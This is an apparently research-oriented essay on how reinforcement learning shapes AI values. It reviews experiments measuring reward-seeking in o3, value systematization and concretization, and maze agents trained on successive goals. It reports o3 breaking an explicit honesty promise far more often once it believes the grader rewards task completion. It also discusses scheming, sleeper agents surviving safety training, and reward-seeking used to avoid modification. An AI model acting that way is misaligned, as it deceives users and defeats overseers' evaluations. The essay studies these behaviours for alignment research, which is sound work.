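A model that tries to please its grader behaves just like one that tries to do what its developers want, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell the two kinds of model apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what models believed about their graders.

The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at successive points in one RL run. The run was meant to make the model more capable and included no safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented news articles, internal memos, academic papers and other documents, about 9,200 per copy. One copy's documents might say that the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and that users prefer single ones, while the other copy's would say the reverse.

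The researchers call a model reward-seeking if its beliefs about the grader affect what it does. By that definition, the model is reward-seeking if each copy then writes code in whichever style it believes the grader prefers. The documents described only what people or graders preferred, not how an AI behaved, so the models had no reward-seeking behaviour to copy.

The researchers had first described one preference at a time, but this gave misleading results. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that European law required a certain way of writing loops. It concluded that the leadership must support the law, and it wrote its loops that way. Someone who saw only the code might have thought the model wanted to please European regulators. Giving the two authorities opposite preferences prevents the model from assuming that they agree.

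Researchers tested the improved method on three versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained for this purpose: one to please graders, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please.

They then tested o3 on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, it sided more with the grader as RL went on, though the strength of the trend varied between sets. Its choices between authorities other than the grader changed comparatively little, so o3 had probably not just become more responsive to anything in the documents.

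In another test, o3 explicitly promised to be honest, then was given a coding task it could complete only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise. In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference to the grader's.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
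|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Believing that the grader rewarded finishing the task rather than honesty roughly doubled the early version's odds of breaking its promise and multiplied the late version's odds by about 68.

The late version had already broken its promise in nearly 87% of attempts before it read any documents. So the documents about a grader that rewards finishing the task had little effect, and the large difference came from those about a grader that rewards honesty. The early version broke its promise less often after reading either set than before. The researchers suspect that both sets made honesty more prominent in its thinking.

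The promise test makes dishonesty useful, so it can help show whether a model values honesty or only uses it as a strategy. In the late version, honesty looks much more like a strategy for earning reward than something the model valued for its own sake. But the test doesn't establish that o3 ever valued honesty that way, so it isn't clear evidence that RL turned a value into a strategy.

The experiment also tests the effect of more RL, not of more varied tasks. Højmark and colleagues offer an explanation like the toy model's, that paying attention to the grader is a general strategy that scores well in many environments. Testing this explanation would require training similar models for the same length of time on different numbers of tasks.

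Training on a narrow skill, like training on many different tasks, can make a model more sensitive to its grader. A version of gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat on tests shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

A commenter in an online discussion of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* expected safety training to make a model follow its developers' wishes more. The commenter also thought it odd for a company's leadership to have a firm policy on quotation marks, which might have made the model take that preference less seriously. This is a fair point about the coding tests, but not about the promise test, since a company could plausibly care about honesty.

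### No such effect in Olmo 3

A small replication on another model did not reproduce the result. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports applying the same method to Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after its RL on tasks with checkable answers. RL did not make Olmo 3 side more with its grader.

More RL does seem to affect how Olmo models think about tests. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* compares two models that differ only in that one received about three more weeks of this kind of RL. The extra training roughly doubled how often the model mentioned that it might be being tested. But a model can notice that it is being tested without caring what the grader thinks.

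The toy model is compatible with both results. In the model, reward-seeking takes over only if the skill gap, the transfer and the variety of tasks are all large enough, and Olmo 3's training may have fallen short on any of the three. But nobody has measured these quantities for either o3 or Olmo 3, so the toy model could have fit almost any pair of results.

*Physics of RL* proposes a better test. Researchers would choose or adjust a set of tasks so that reasoning about reward gives a known advantage, and fine-tune a language model to reason this way some of the time. They would then train it on one task at a time, measure how much each skill transfers, and train it again on several tasks together. If the toy model is right, reward-seeking should take over from a lower starting probability when there are more tasks. *Physics of RL* describes existing RL runs as too complicated to test the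 assumptions one by one.

### General motives, long descriptions and other values

The toy model has no term for how long a motive takes to describe, so a long motive that transfers well can prevail over a short habit that doesn't. Length could still affect a motive's starting chance. If each extra bit halved that chance, as it might if training resembles a random draw, it would roughly double the number of tasks needed for the motive to prevail. A motive ten bits longer would need about a thousand times as many. Varied training therefore doesn't replace a preference for short descriptions, but it can sometimes overcome one.

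A reward-seeker still needs to know a lot about individual tasks, including what a grader of code checks, what a grader of essays likes, and how to produce both. If it once valued elegant code and clear prose for their own sake, and now produces them only to earn reward, it has fewer values but about as many strategies. This would be a case of value systematization. If an AI never valued elegance or clarity and acquired a single aim during training, this would not be value systematization, because it had no separate values to systematize.

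Training on many different tasks can explain why an AI ends up with some general motive, but not which one, because other motives could transfer just as well as reward-seeking. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is one of several motives that training favours equally strongly. An AI that sincerely wanted to do what its developers intended would also have one aim for every task, and would earn just as much reward wherever the graders rewarded that.

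The o3 experiment also may not have measured a value at all. As OpenAI points out in its account of the work, a reward-seeker may want the grader's approval for its own sake or to protect some other objective, for example by avoiding modification. Both kinds of AI would change their behaviour when their beliefs about the grader changed, so they would get the same results on the test. An AI of the second kind could have any number of values and seek reward as a strategy for serving all of them.

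A model may also seek reward in only some situations. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a model could rely on habits of satisfying users in ordinary conversation, and reason about graders only on tasks that resemble its RL training. They define reward-seeking relative to a particular range of tasks, and their results are mostly about coding. Such a model would have a broader motive than "write good loops", but one that is narrower than "earn reward" and takes longer to describe.

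Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, describes how developers might accidentally remove such a limit. A model that can recognize automated graders may satisfy them to the letter, but try harder to understand what a person really wants. If its developers removed its general knowledge about automated grading, it might no longer be able to tell the two situations apart. Following instructions to the letter would still earn high reward in training, so the model might start to treat people the same way. Puria doesn't think this is the most likely outcome, but if it happened, a motive would have become broader because the model knew less.

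## An agent that valued resources and is now rewarded only for money

An agent's values can also become more specific and narrower in scope, which Ngo calls value concretization in *Value systematization*. He imagines an AI that has learned to value acquiring resources. Its developers then fine-tune it in environments where money is the only resource, so an AI that valued only money would earn just as much reward. If "acquire money" is also the simpler value, Ngo thinks it could gradually replace the broader one.

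If two values earn the same reward, reward alone can't determine which one the agent ends up with. That depends on which value is shorter to express in the agent's concepts, whether the broader value still affects what the agent does, and how far training moves the network's weights.

### When the narrower value wins

The table gives the length of each value for three agents, at ten bits per concept.

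| The agent has concepts for | "Acquire resources" | "Acquire money" |
|---|---|---|
| Money, energy, tools and data, but not resources in general | 40 bits | 10 bits |
| Both money and resources | 10 bits | 10 bits |
| Resources, but not the kind of money in its new environment | 10 bits | 30 bits |

The first agent has to list four kinds of resource, so valuing only money shortens the description of its values by 30 bits. The last agent has to build its idea of money from three other concepts, so the broader value is shorter to describe. A language model trained on human writing surely has concepts of both resources and money, so it belongs in the middle row, and a preference for short descriptions gives it no reason to change.

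The broader value may still affect what the agent does. Suppose each attempt at a task lasts 100 steps and the agent can earn $1 per step. An agent that values resources spends five steps looking for tools, finds none, and earns $95. An agent that values only money earns $100, so reward favours the narrower value even if that value takes longer to state. But if the search usually turns up a tool that brings in another $10, the agent that values resources usually earns $105, and reward favours the broader value.

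Even if the broader value has no effect on reward, weight decay can weaken it, depending on how the network stores it. Suppose one network has a separate weight for each resource, each starting at 2. Another has a general weight *g*, which attracts it to every resource, and a weight *m* for money alone. Its attraction to money is *g* + *m*, with *g* starting at 2 and *m* at 0. Reward keeps each network's attraction to money at 2, while weight decay shrinks every weight by one part in 100,000 per step.

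| Attraction to tools | At the start | After 10,000 steps | After 100,000 steps | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate weights | 2 | 1.81 | 0.74 | 0 |
| General weight plus money weight | 2 | 1.90 | 1.37 | 1 |

The first network eventually values only money, because nothing restores the weight for tools as it shrinks. In the second, the general weight still helps the network earn money. The penalty *g*² + *m*² is smallest when both weights equal 1, so the network settles at valuing tools half as much as before. In either network, 1,000 steps of fine-tuning would change almost nothing.

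Ngo mentions two other things that could slow the change. The earlier layers of a network can be harder to alter than the later ones, so values stored there may last longer. Developers may also limit changes, for instance by lowering the learning rate, because a network whose core parts keep shifting is unreliable.

### Narrower values in people

Ngo gives three possible human examples. Someone who wants to do good in general comes to care mainly about particular causes, someone who wants a successful career comes to care about particular ambitions, and someone who values friendship comes to care about particular friends.

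These people's values get narrower, but probably not shorter to describe. For example, "friendship" might take ten bits to specify, while naming five particular friends takes fifty. Shared history explains the narrowing better than a preference for short descriptions does.

People who adopt an institution's measure of success are closer to the money example. *Value Capture*, an article in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, argues that institutions need measures they can apply at scale and record easily, so they favour what is simple to count over what is subtle. A student who starts out wanting to understand history but ends up wanting high marks has a narrower value that is also clearer and easier to share. The article describes this clarity as part of the attraction. But the institution simplified the measure before the student adopted it, so the student's preference for simplicity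 may have had little to do with the change.

### How to tell the two movements apart

| | Systematization | Concretization |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Cases that the agent's values don't cover, or on which they conflict | Training that involves only part of what a value covers |
| Change in scope | Several values become special cases of a broader one | A value shrinks to one of its own special cases |
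| Behaviour in training | Can stay the same if the old values survive as strategies | Stays nearly the same, because both versions earn the same reward |
| Behaviour in new situations | The agent applies the broader value, even against an old one | The agent ignores things it used to pursue |
| Revealing observation | It abandons an old value that no longer serves the new one | It turns down a free resource that it can't turn into money |

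To test for concretization, someone could offer the agent a barrel of fuel that it may keep but never sell. An agent that still values resources will take the barrel, but one that values only money has no reason to unless the fuel would help it earn more.

One could test for systematization by offering the agent something that was never among its values. An agent that once valued money, tools and energy separately, and now values resources in general, should also want land. It should trade tools for land whenever doing so increases its total resources.

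The fuel test can mislead, because an outdated cached strategy can look like concretization as easily as systematization. An agent that still values resources might refuse the fuel out of a habit of pursuing money. If it accepts the fuel after thinking about why it wanted money, it hasn't lost the broader value.

### The leftover value

Ngo also thinks that systematization could lead to concretization. Suppose an AI has several values and merges all but one of them into a broader value. The leftover value will probably be disproportionately complex, so the AI could make its values much simpler by discarding it.

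For example, suppose an agent has ten values that take 10 bits each, or 100 bits in total. If it merges nine of them into one value of 15 bits, the total falls to 25 bits, and the tenth value's share rises from 10% to 40%. But dropping the tenth value would save 10 bits, the same as before the merger.

An agent that will give up a value to save 8 bits would have dropped the tenth value before the merger, while one that requires a saving of 12 bits will keep it both before and after. The merger makes no difference unless something else changes, and that depends on what else the agent has to store.

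| What the agent stores | Saved by dropping the tenth value before the merger | Saved after the merger |
|---|---|---|
| The values only | 10 bits | 10 bits |
| The values, plus exchange rates at 7 bits each | 17 bits | 17 bits |
| The values, plus a one-bit priority for each pair | 19 bits | 11 bits |
| The values, plus 25 bits of concepts that all ten original values share | 10 bits | 35 bits |

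With pairwise priorities, the tenth value takes fewer bits to keep after the merger, because the agent has to rank it against only one other value instead of nine. Ngo's argument works in the last row, provided the merged value doesn't need the shared concepts. The other nine values also needed the 25 bits for those concepts before the merger, but afterwards the agent keeps them only for the tenth.

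So the argument needs an extra premise: that the merger makes the leftover value harder to keep, that the pressure to drop a value depends on its share of the total, or that the agent has a fixed limit on the total size of its values. With a limit of 20 bits, for example, dropping the tenth value after the merger takes the agent from 25 bits to 15, which is within the limit. Without the merger, dropping it would have left 90 bits. Ngo doesn't defend any of these premises, and the last row is plausible only if the agent doesn't need the shared concepts to understand the world.

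The commenter who thought agents might delete values that never change a decision also suggested a smaller saving in computation. If a value occasionally outweighs the others, the agent can replace it with a version that activates only in those cases and still act exactly as before. The new value is narrower but may have a longer description, since "fuel, when there are at least fifty barrels" takes more bits than "fuel".

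### Could narrowing remove a hidden goal?

Ngo is particularly interested in whether concretization could prevent scheming, which he calls deceptive alignment. An AI that held human values would earn as much reward as a schemer. If the schemer's hidden goal rarely affects its actions directly, it might be simpler for the AI to be motivated by human values. Ngo suggests that a network could make this change by pruning circuits it doesn't use, and that concretization might constantly push models back towards good behaviour.

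A hidden goal is harder to remove than an unused interest in tools, because the goal is the AI's reason for behaving well. If training weakened the goal before the AI had another reason, the AI would behave worse and receive less reward, and training would probably reverse the change. A direct concern for people would have to develop alongside the goal and gradually replace it.

That replacement could improve performance. As Carlsmith notes in *The goal-guarding hypothesis*, a scheming AI has to think about its training, work out that it should scheme, and check whether it is time to stop cooperating. If this takes 20 of every 1,000 steps, an AI that wanted to do the task for its own sake would need only 980.

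Reward also doesn't depend on what the hidden goal is. Carlsmith credits Grace with pointing out that an AI that wants paperclips and one that wants staples could have the same reason to fake good behaviour. Training could therefore turn one into the other, letting the goal "float around". In that case, a pressure towards simplicity might make the goal simpler without removing it, as in Ngo's 2024 argument. The goal could also get narrower and remain dangerous. Carlsmith imagines training changing an AI that wants paperclips into one that wants only blue ones.

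The opposite prediction, which Carlsmith calls the crystallization hypothesis, is that an AI's goals basically stop changing once it aims for high reward. Its goals would already point it in the best direction, so training would improve only its abilities.

Carlsmith doubts this, and imagines an altruist who has no interest in bricks but agrees to stack them for a million years in return for billions of dollars to give away. During that time, a machine adjusts the altruist's brain to reinforce better brick-stacking. Carlsmith thinks the altruist could well come to love good brick-stacking for its own sake, because the habits of attention that make someone good at a task are hard to separate from caring about the task.

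The example supports part of Ngo's suggestion, because the altruist comes to value work that began as a strategy. But the altruist could love bricks and still want to give the money away. In another of Carlsmith's examples, an animal rights activist works on a factory farm for decades to earn money for the cause. The activist might become less sensitive to the animals nearby but still donate the money at the end. Carlsmith doesn't know how large such changes would be, though he suspects that under strong pressure to perform, they could continue until the old values were gone.

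### One process or two?

The commenter who argued with Ngo about Alice and Bob thought that systematization and concretization were the same process in opposite directions. On this view, an agent models the world at several levels of abstraction, from atoms to objects or from individuals to countries, and translates its values to whichever level it is using. An agent that aims at a healthy economy for the sake of Alice and Bob is translating its values upwards. An agent that values resources but deals only with money translates them downwards, by working out how much each dollar adds to its resources.

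Both translations produce strategies, and a strategy becomes a value only if the agent forgets what it was for. The level at which people usually think would then determine whether their values become broader or narrower.

Translating values to a higher level can shorten their description, because the higher level has fewer things to value and several values can become one. Translating to a lower level can lengthen it, because one value can become many. Translated in full, "resources" becomes money, energy, tools, data and everything else the agent could use. The agent ends up valuing only money if money is all it deals with, or if it forgets the rest of the list. So translation can explain, without assuming a preference for simplicity, why a value gets narrower, but it can't explain why the narrower value would be simpler.

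Another commenter denied that either process was special, arguing that people constantly run models at different levels, and each level adjusts to prediction errors from the levels above and below it. For example, a sensation of cold leads to a general aim of staying warm, and then to narrower aims about clothes. Ngo replied that something everyone's brain does all the time doesn't explain why some people systematize far more than others of similar intelligence. The same objection applies to concretization if some people's values narrow much more than others'.

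### Do unused dispositions fade?

Ngo asked readers for research on networks that prune circuits they no longer use. A month earlier, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) had reported in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* a network losing a general skill it no longer needed. They trained small networks to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. A network can memorize the answers it sees, which takes more weight for every extra example, or learn a general method, which takes the same weight however many examples there are. With enough examples, the general method needs less weight, so weight decay favours it.

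Varma and colleagues predicted that the reverse should also happen. They took networks that had learned the general method and trained them further on a small part of the original data. When the number of examples fell below a threshold, which they put at somewhat below 1,500 of the 12,769 possible sums, memorizing needed less weight than the general method, and the networks went from perfect accuracy on new sums to almost none. They called this ungrokking. The change was sharp, and its extent didn't depend on the strength of the weight decay.

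Ungrokking closely resembles the change from valuing resources to valuing money. The general method also gave correct answers on the smaller dataset, but it disappeared because a narrower solution needed smaller weights. It survived when the dataset was above the threshold size. However, adding numbers is a skill rather than a value, and Varma and colleagues expect less abrupt changes in realistic networks, where many circuits contribute to good performance.

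Unused dispositions can take much longer to disappear than the behaviour they produce. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained models on an artificial language with several interchangeable ways to write each symbol. They then fine-tuned the models on text that used only some of those ways. When the text kept three of six ways, the models soon almost stopped using the other three. But they could still interpret those three, and lost this ability only after orders of magnitude more training.

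The two changes also depended differently on the learning rate. Dividing it by ten made the change in behaviour take ten times as long and the loss of the underlying representations take a hundred times as long. Luo and colleagues explain that fine-tuning steadily pushed against using the missing forms, while only random noise in the updates wore down the ability to interpret them. When each step is a tenth as long, a weight pushed steadily in one direction needs ten times as many steps to move the same distance, while a weight moving at random typically needs about a hundred times as many.

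In a test of this, training no longer pushed against forms the model already rarely used, and the representations faded just as fast. Strong weight decay made them fade sooner, while a pull towards the original weights slowed the loss and could prevent it.

The same pattern appeared in a model that had learned English and French and was then trained only on English. It stopped writing French well before the hundredth step, but began to lose its grasp of French only after that. The model recovered its French immediately if training on French resumed before this loss began, but relearned it much less easily if training resumed later. Larger models trained to write code showed similar results only in limited cases.

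An AI fine-tuned on money could therefore stop pursuing other resources long before it lost the disposition to want them. Random drift wears away whatever training doesn't maintain, and it could damage a simple value as easily as a complex one.

Two other experiments found traces of dispositions that models rarely or never expressed. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), a model learned facts one after another from repeated statements. When it could no longer answer any question about a fact, it often gave the newest fact instead, but the original statement kept about 69% of its gain in log-probability. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) followed an owl-related trait through ten generations of models, each trained on number sequences from the one before. The share of answers that expressed the trait fell from 55.6% in the first generation to 21.1%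 in the tenth, but an internal measure of the trait was still roughly half its level in the original teacher.

Sleeper agents are closer to a hidden goal. Researchers train these models to behave badly only when a particular trigger appears, so the bad behaviour normally stays unused. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) describes work by Hubinger and colleagues in which the bad behaviour persisted through common safety training. But according to Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming*, smaller sleeper agents can lose the behaviour during training that isn't meant to elicit it.

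Retraining could help show whether the AI in Ngo's example had lost its broader value. After fine-tuning it on money, developers could briefly reward it for collecting fuel, then see whether it also began to collect tools. If it began collecting tools much sooner than a similar AI that had only ever valued money, some of its old interest in resources had probably survived.

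## Maze agents trained on one goal and then another

To tell whether an old value has survived new training, it helps to know exactly what the agent learned first, which is hard with a large language model. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) avoided this problem by training small agents from scratch to find one coloured shape in a maze, then training copies of them to find another.

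Each maze is an eight-by-eight grid in which roughly a fifth of the squares are walls, and the agent sees it as a picture. The agent earns 1 point for reaching the goal and loses 0.1 for every other step, and the attempt ends after 200 steps. The goals were twelve objects, one for each combination of three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring). Brown and Young trained one agent on each object for three million steps. They then trained separate copies of each agent on each of the eight red or black objects for another three million, which gave 96 two-stage agents and 108 agents in all. For a later analysis they added 190 agents whose training mazes could also contain a distractor, an object that earned nothing, bringing the total to 298.

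The researchers tested what the agents had come to want by putting two objects in a maze and recording which one the agent reached first, if either. The test objects included a new colour (green) and two new shapes (the circle and the hollow diamond). Four colours and six shapes make 24 objects and 276 pairs, and each agent attempted 100 mazes for every pair.

### One score per object

Brown and Young call an agent's choices coherent if a single score for each object predicts them. The chance of choosing A over B depends only on the difference between their scores:

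*P*(A over B) = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(*V*<sub>A</sub> − *V*<sub>B</sub>)</sup>)

This rules out circular preferences and also fixes how strong each preference must be. If an agent chooses A over B three times out of four, and B over C three times out of four, both odds are 3 to 1. They multiply to 9 to 1, so the agent should choose A over C 90% of the time.

For each agent, the researchers fitted scores to three quarters of the pairs, using the Elo method that rates chess players, and used those scores to predict which object the agent reached more often in each remaining pair. The predictions were correct for an average of 89.73% of these held-out pairs, excluding near-ties. Scores would do no better than chance for the clock-face agent with 1,001 outcomes, because each of its outcomes beats exactly half of the others.

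Some of the remaining errors are probably noise. The researchers counted an agent as preferring one of two objects if it reached that object at least 10 percentage points more often than the other. An agent with no preference would show a gap that large by chance in over a third of such tests.

Nobody had traded with these agents, so money pumps can't explain why their choices were coherent. Training hadn't taught them to rank objects either, because the first 108 agents never saw two objects in one maze and the others saw only a goal and a distractor. A simpler explanation is that each object attracts the agent by an amount that doesn't depend on what else is in the maze. Any agent like that will have coherent preferences without doing anything to make them coherent.

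### From 276 pairs to ten features

The scores also compress the agent's behaviour from 276 separate preferences to 24 numbers, or to ten if each object's score is the sum of one score for its colour and one for its shape. The table shows how much accuracy this loses. The error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the predicted chances of the three outcomes (one object, the other or neither) are from the observed ones, and is zero for a perfect prediction.

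| Description | Numbers needed for 298 agents | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| All three outcomes equally likely | 0 | 0.368 |
| Prediction from training history | 57 | 0.151 |
| Ten feature scores per agent | 2,980 | 0.125 |
| 24 object scores per agent | 7,152 | 0.092 |

The shortest description depends on the amount of data, as it did for the moral theories. The 24 object scores save about 0.047 bits per attempt compared with the ten feature scores. Over an agent's 27,600 attempts, they save about 1,300 bits, far more than the 140 bits needed to state the 14 extra scores at ten bits each. With fewer than about eleven attempts per pair, the ten feature scores would give the shorter description. So the agents' preferences are nearly additive, but particular combinations of colour and shape also matter a little.

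### Predicting values from training

The second row of the table comes from a method that Brown and Young call latent policy gradients. It predicts an agent's preferences from a list of the goals it was trained on, without looking at the agent. Instead of simulating the network's 4.8 million parameters, it simulates ten hidden numbers, or latents:

1. A table of weights, the saliency matrix, converts the latents into a score for each feature. An object's value *v* is the sum of its colour score and its shape score.
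2. The chance that the agent reaches a lone object is *e*<sup>*v*</sup> / (1 + *e*<sup>*v*</sup>). With two objects, the chances of reaching the first, the second and neither are in the ratio *e*<sup>*v*₁</sup> : *e*<sup>*v*₂</sup> : 1.
3. For each stage of training, the method adjusts the latents in 100 small steps that make the simulated agent more likely to reach its goal. A second term, with weight τ, rewards some randomness and stops the goal's value from rising above 1/τ.
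4. The second stage starts from the latents that the first stage produced.
5. The method compares its predictions with what the real agents did, adjusts the saliency matrix, τ and the latents' starting value to reduce the error, and repeats the simulation.

All 298 agents share the same 57 numbers, which are the saliency matrix's 55 adjustable entries, τ and the starting value. With the fitted τ of 0.698, a fully learned goal is worth about 1.43, which gives the simulated agent an 81% chance of reaching it.

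Fitting ten separate feature scores to each agent would improve on blind guessing, and the method achieves about 89% of that improvement. It does almost as well on training histories left out of the fitting, with an error of 0.153. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it predicted the two-stage agents with an error of 0.185, about half that of guessing. It picked the preferred object in 87.71% of clear cases, or 79.03% when the researchers left out attempts that reached neither object.

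### How the second goal builds on the first

If each stage of the simulation runs until the goal reaches its full value, the goal's features share the increase still needed in proportion to how fast the agent learns each one. In the fitted model, the learning strengths are about 8.9 for crosses, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for diamonds.

The example below rounds these strengths so that the agent learns crosses twice as fast as the other features. It sets the full value of a goal at 3, starts every score at zero and ignores any effect that training has on features the goal doesn't have.

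| Training | Red | Blue | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 2 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Blue cross, then red cross | 0.33 | 1 | 0 | 2.67 |

In the third row, the first stage gives red and diamond 1.5 each. A red cross is already worth 1.5 when the second stage begins, so red and cross share an increase of only 1.5.

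The real agents showed the same patterns. Features of the first goal kept much of their value after the second stage, even if the second goal shared neither its color nor its shape. For example, an agent trained on blue diamonds and then red crosses still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. The second-stage mazes contained no blue diamonds for it to waste time on, so training there did not discourage these preferences.

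When the two goals shared a feature, that feature gained value, and the new feature gained much less than it did when trained alone. For example, an agent trained on red diamonds and then red crosses valued red more than before, but valued crosses far less than an agent trained only on red crosses did. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals blocking. If a tone already predicts food, an animal learns little about a light that later appears together with the tone. Brown and Young based their method partly on the Rescorla–Wagner model of conditioning, which predicts this effect.

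Blocking makes the order of training matter. In the example, crosses are worth 2 if the red cross is the first goal and 1 if it is the second. In the real agents, the cross shape also often ended up with much less value when it belonged to the second goal. The order made little difference when the two goals shared no feature.

The order of the training stages explains only a small part of the agents' behaviour. A version of the method that ignored the order had an error of 0.153, barely worse than the full method's 0.151. A version that ignored the first stage did much worse, at 0.204. Knowing all of an agent's goals is therefore much more important for predicting what it will pursue than knowing which came last.

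### Broader, narrower or unchanged

Many of the agents' values look broader than their training. An agent that had only seen red crosses also pursued crosses of other colours. But this isn't systematization as Ngo defines it in *Value systematization*, because the agent had no earlier values.

A preference for short descriptions also can't explain which way the value broadened. "Cross" and "red" are equally short if each is one concept, yet the agent trained on red crosses favoured the shape, while one trained on red diamonds favoured the colour. The direction depended on how easily the network learned each feature. Black, the colour of the walls, had the weakest effect.

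The agent trained on red diamonds and then red crosses comes closest to value systematization, because its strengthened preference for red covers both goals. If it had systematized its values completely, red would be worth 3 in the example and the two shapes would be worth 0. It would pursue a red ring as readily as a red diamond, and would still reach both training goals just as often. That solution needs one score instead of three, but the simulated training doesn't produce it. Each training stage makes the smallest change to the latents that gives the new goal its full value, and nothing in the procedure removes scores that have become unnecessary.

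The results offer less support for value concretization, which could have led an agent trained on blue crosses and then red crosses to value only red crosses. In the example, the general attraction to crosses rises from 2 to 2.67, while the attraction to red rises by only 0.33. Because the old value already earned most of the reward, training put little pressure on the agent to learn anything more specific. An AI that valued resources and was then rewarded only for money might keep its broader value for the same reason. The mazes don't fully test this, because no agent was first rewarded for a wide range of objects.

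Distractors could make a value narrower. Suppose the goal is a red cross, the distractor is a blue cross, and the agent always reaches one of them. In the equations for latent policy gradients, red then gains value and blue loses it, but crosses gain none, because valuing them more would make both objects more attractive. Reward drives this change, as it did for the agent that wasted steps looking for tools, because every trip to a blue cross uses up steps.

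The two-stage agents mostly show that earlier values persist. An agent trained on two goals with nothing in common ends up valuing four features instead of two, so its values take longer to describe. Brown and Young found that agents trained on a greater variety of features pursued more of the test objects. This persistence resembles the conservatism that Ngo expects from gradient descent.

### Earlier values in language models

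Whether language models keep earlier preferences in the same way depends on how developers train them later. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B on survey answers typical of Democrats or Republicans, mixed in eleven proportions, then trained each version again. A second round of supervised fine-tuning, in which the model copies example answers, could remove any earlier preference if the new answers were roughly balanced between the parties. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour one answer over another, left much of the first preference in place. DPO brought a strongly partisan model back to the middle only when a clear majority of the answers came from the other party.

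Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, likewise found that supervised fine-tuning largely set a model's values and that later preference training rarely changed them. One reason was that the preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets express nearly the same values. When the researchers built a dataset in which those answers expressed different values, preference training could change the model's values. According to *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026), training a model to be helpful weakened the compassion for animals it had learned earlier, while training it to write code did not. These results fit the maze experiments, where a second stage of training without blue diamonds left the agents' preference for them largely intact.

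A preference that later training has reversed may also be easier to bring back. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned their models once more, towards the party each model now agreed with less. Among models with two stages of training, those whose second stage had reversed their first preference changed 35 to 37% of the answers tested, compared with 20 to 26% for those that had kept one preference throughout. But models that had begun neutral changed 29 to 36%, so the reversed models may have changed more only because they had less training in their final preference, and little of the old one may have been left.

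### What the scores leave out

The ten-number summary works partly because Brown and Young built every object from one colour and one shape, so a short description was possible from the start. Honesty and loyalty aren't combinations of a few visible features, and the researchers note that their additive model may fail for goals that don't break down this way.

The scores also average over many mazes. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) studied an earlier agent that sometimes went to a piece of cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner, where the cheese had been in training. Three facts about the maze predicted its destination with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. A single score for cheese would not have shown this dependence on the maze. Brown and Young's agents could have similar habits that their scores don't capture.

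Researchers have fitted scores like these to language models too. *Utility Engineering* (2025) reports that models' stated preferences become more coherent as the models become more capable. But Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, found circular preferences that a single ranking with random noise can't explain. When they asked one model whom a runaway car should hit, it chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. A mixture of several rankings often predicted the models' choices better than one ranking did.

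Scores that accurately predict a model's choices may not describe what motivates it. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted scores that predicted 94.4% of seven language models' held-out choices between outcomes, such as saving different groups of people. They then had the models write essays and other texts for a contest in which winning would bring about an outcome with either a high or a low score. Blind judges preferred the text written for the high-scoring outcome 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. Simply urging the models to do well produced the better text 76.8% of the time.

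Brown and Young's scores come closer to measuring motives, because they are based on where the agents went. But an agent that goes to a green circle after training on rings might value round things in general, or might be unable to tell the two shapes apart in a picture only 16 pixels wide. As *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out, an agent can act sensibly on mistaken beliefs about its surroundings, so its behaviour alone doesn't establish what it is trying to do. The ten latents predict the maze agents' choices fairly well, but nobody has shown that the agents contain anything like them. The latents are the researchers' short description, and the network may produce the same choices in a much more complicated way.

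The experiment used one kind of vision network, one training algorithm and at most two training stages, with one run for each sequence of goals. The agents also had no way to reflect on what they wanted, so the results are evidence only about how training changes values. Brown and Young suggest testing other networks and longer training sequences. It would also be useful to add a third stage that rewards every red object, to see whether an agent with separate preferences for diamonds and crosses ever replaces them with a single preference for red.
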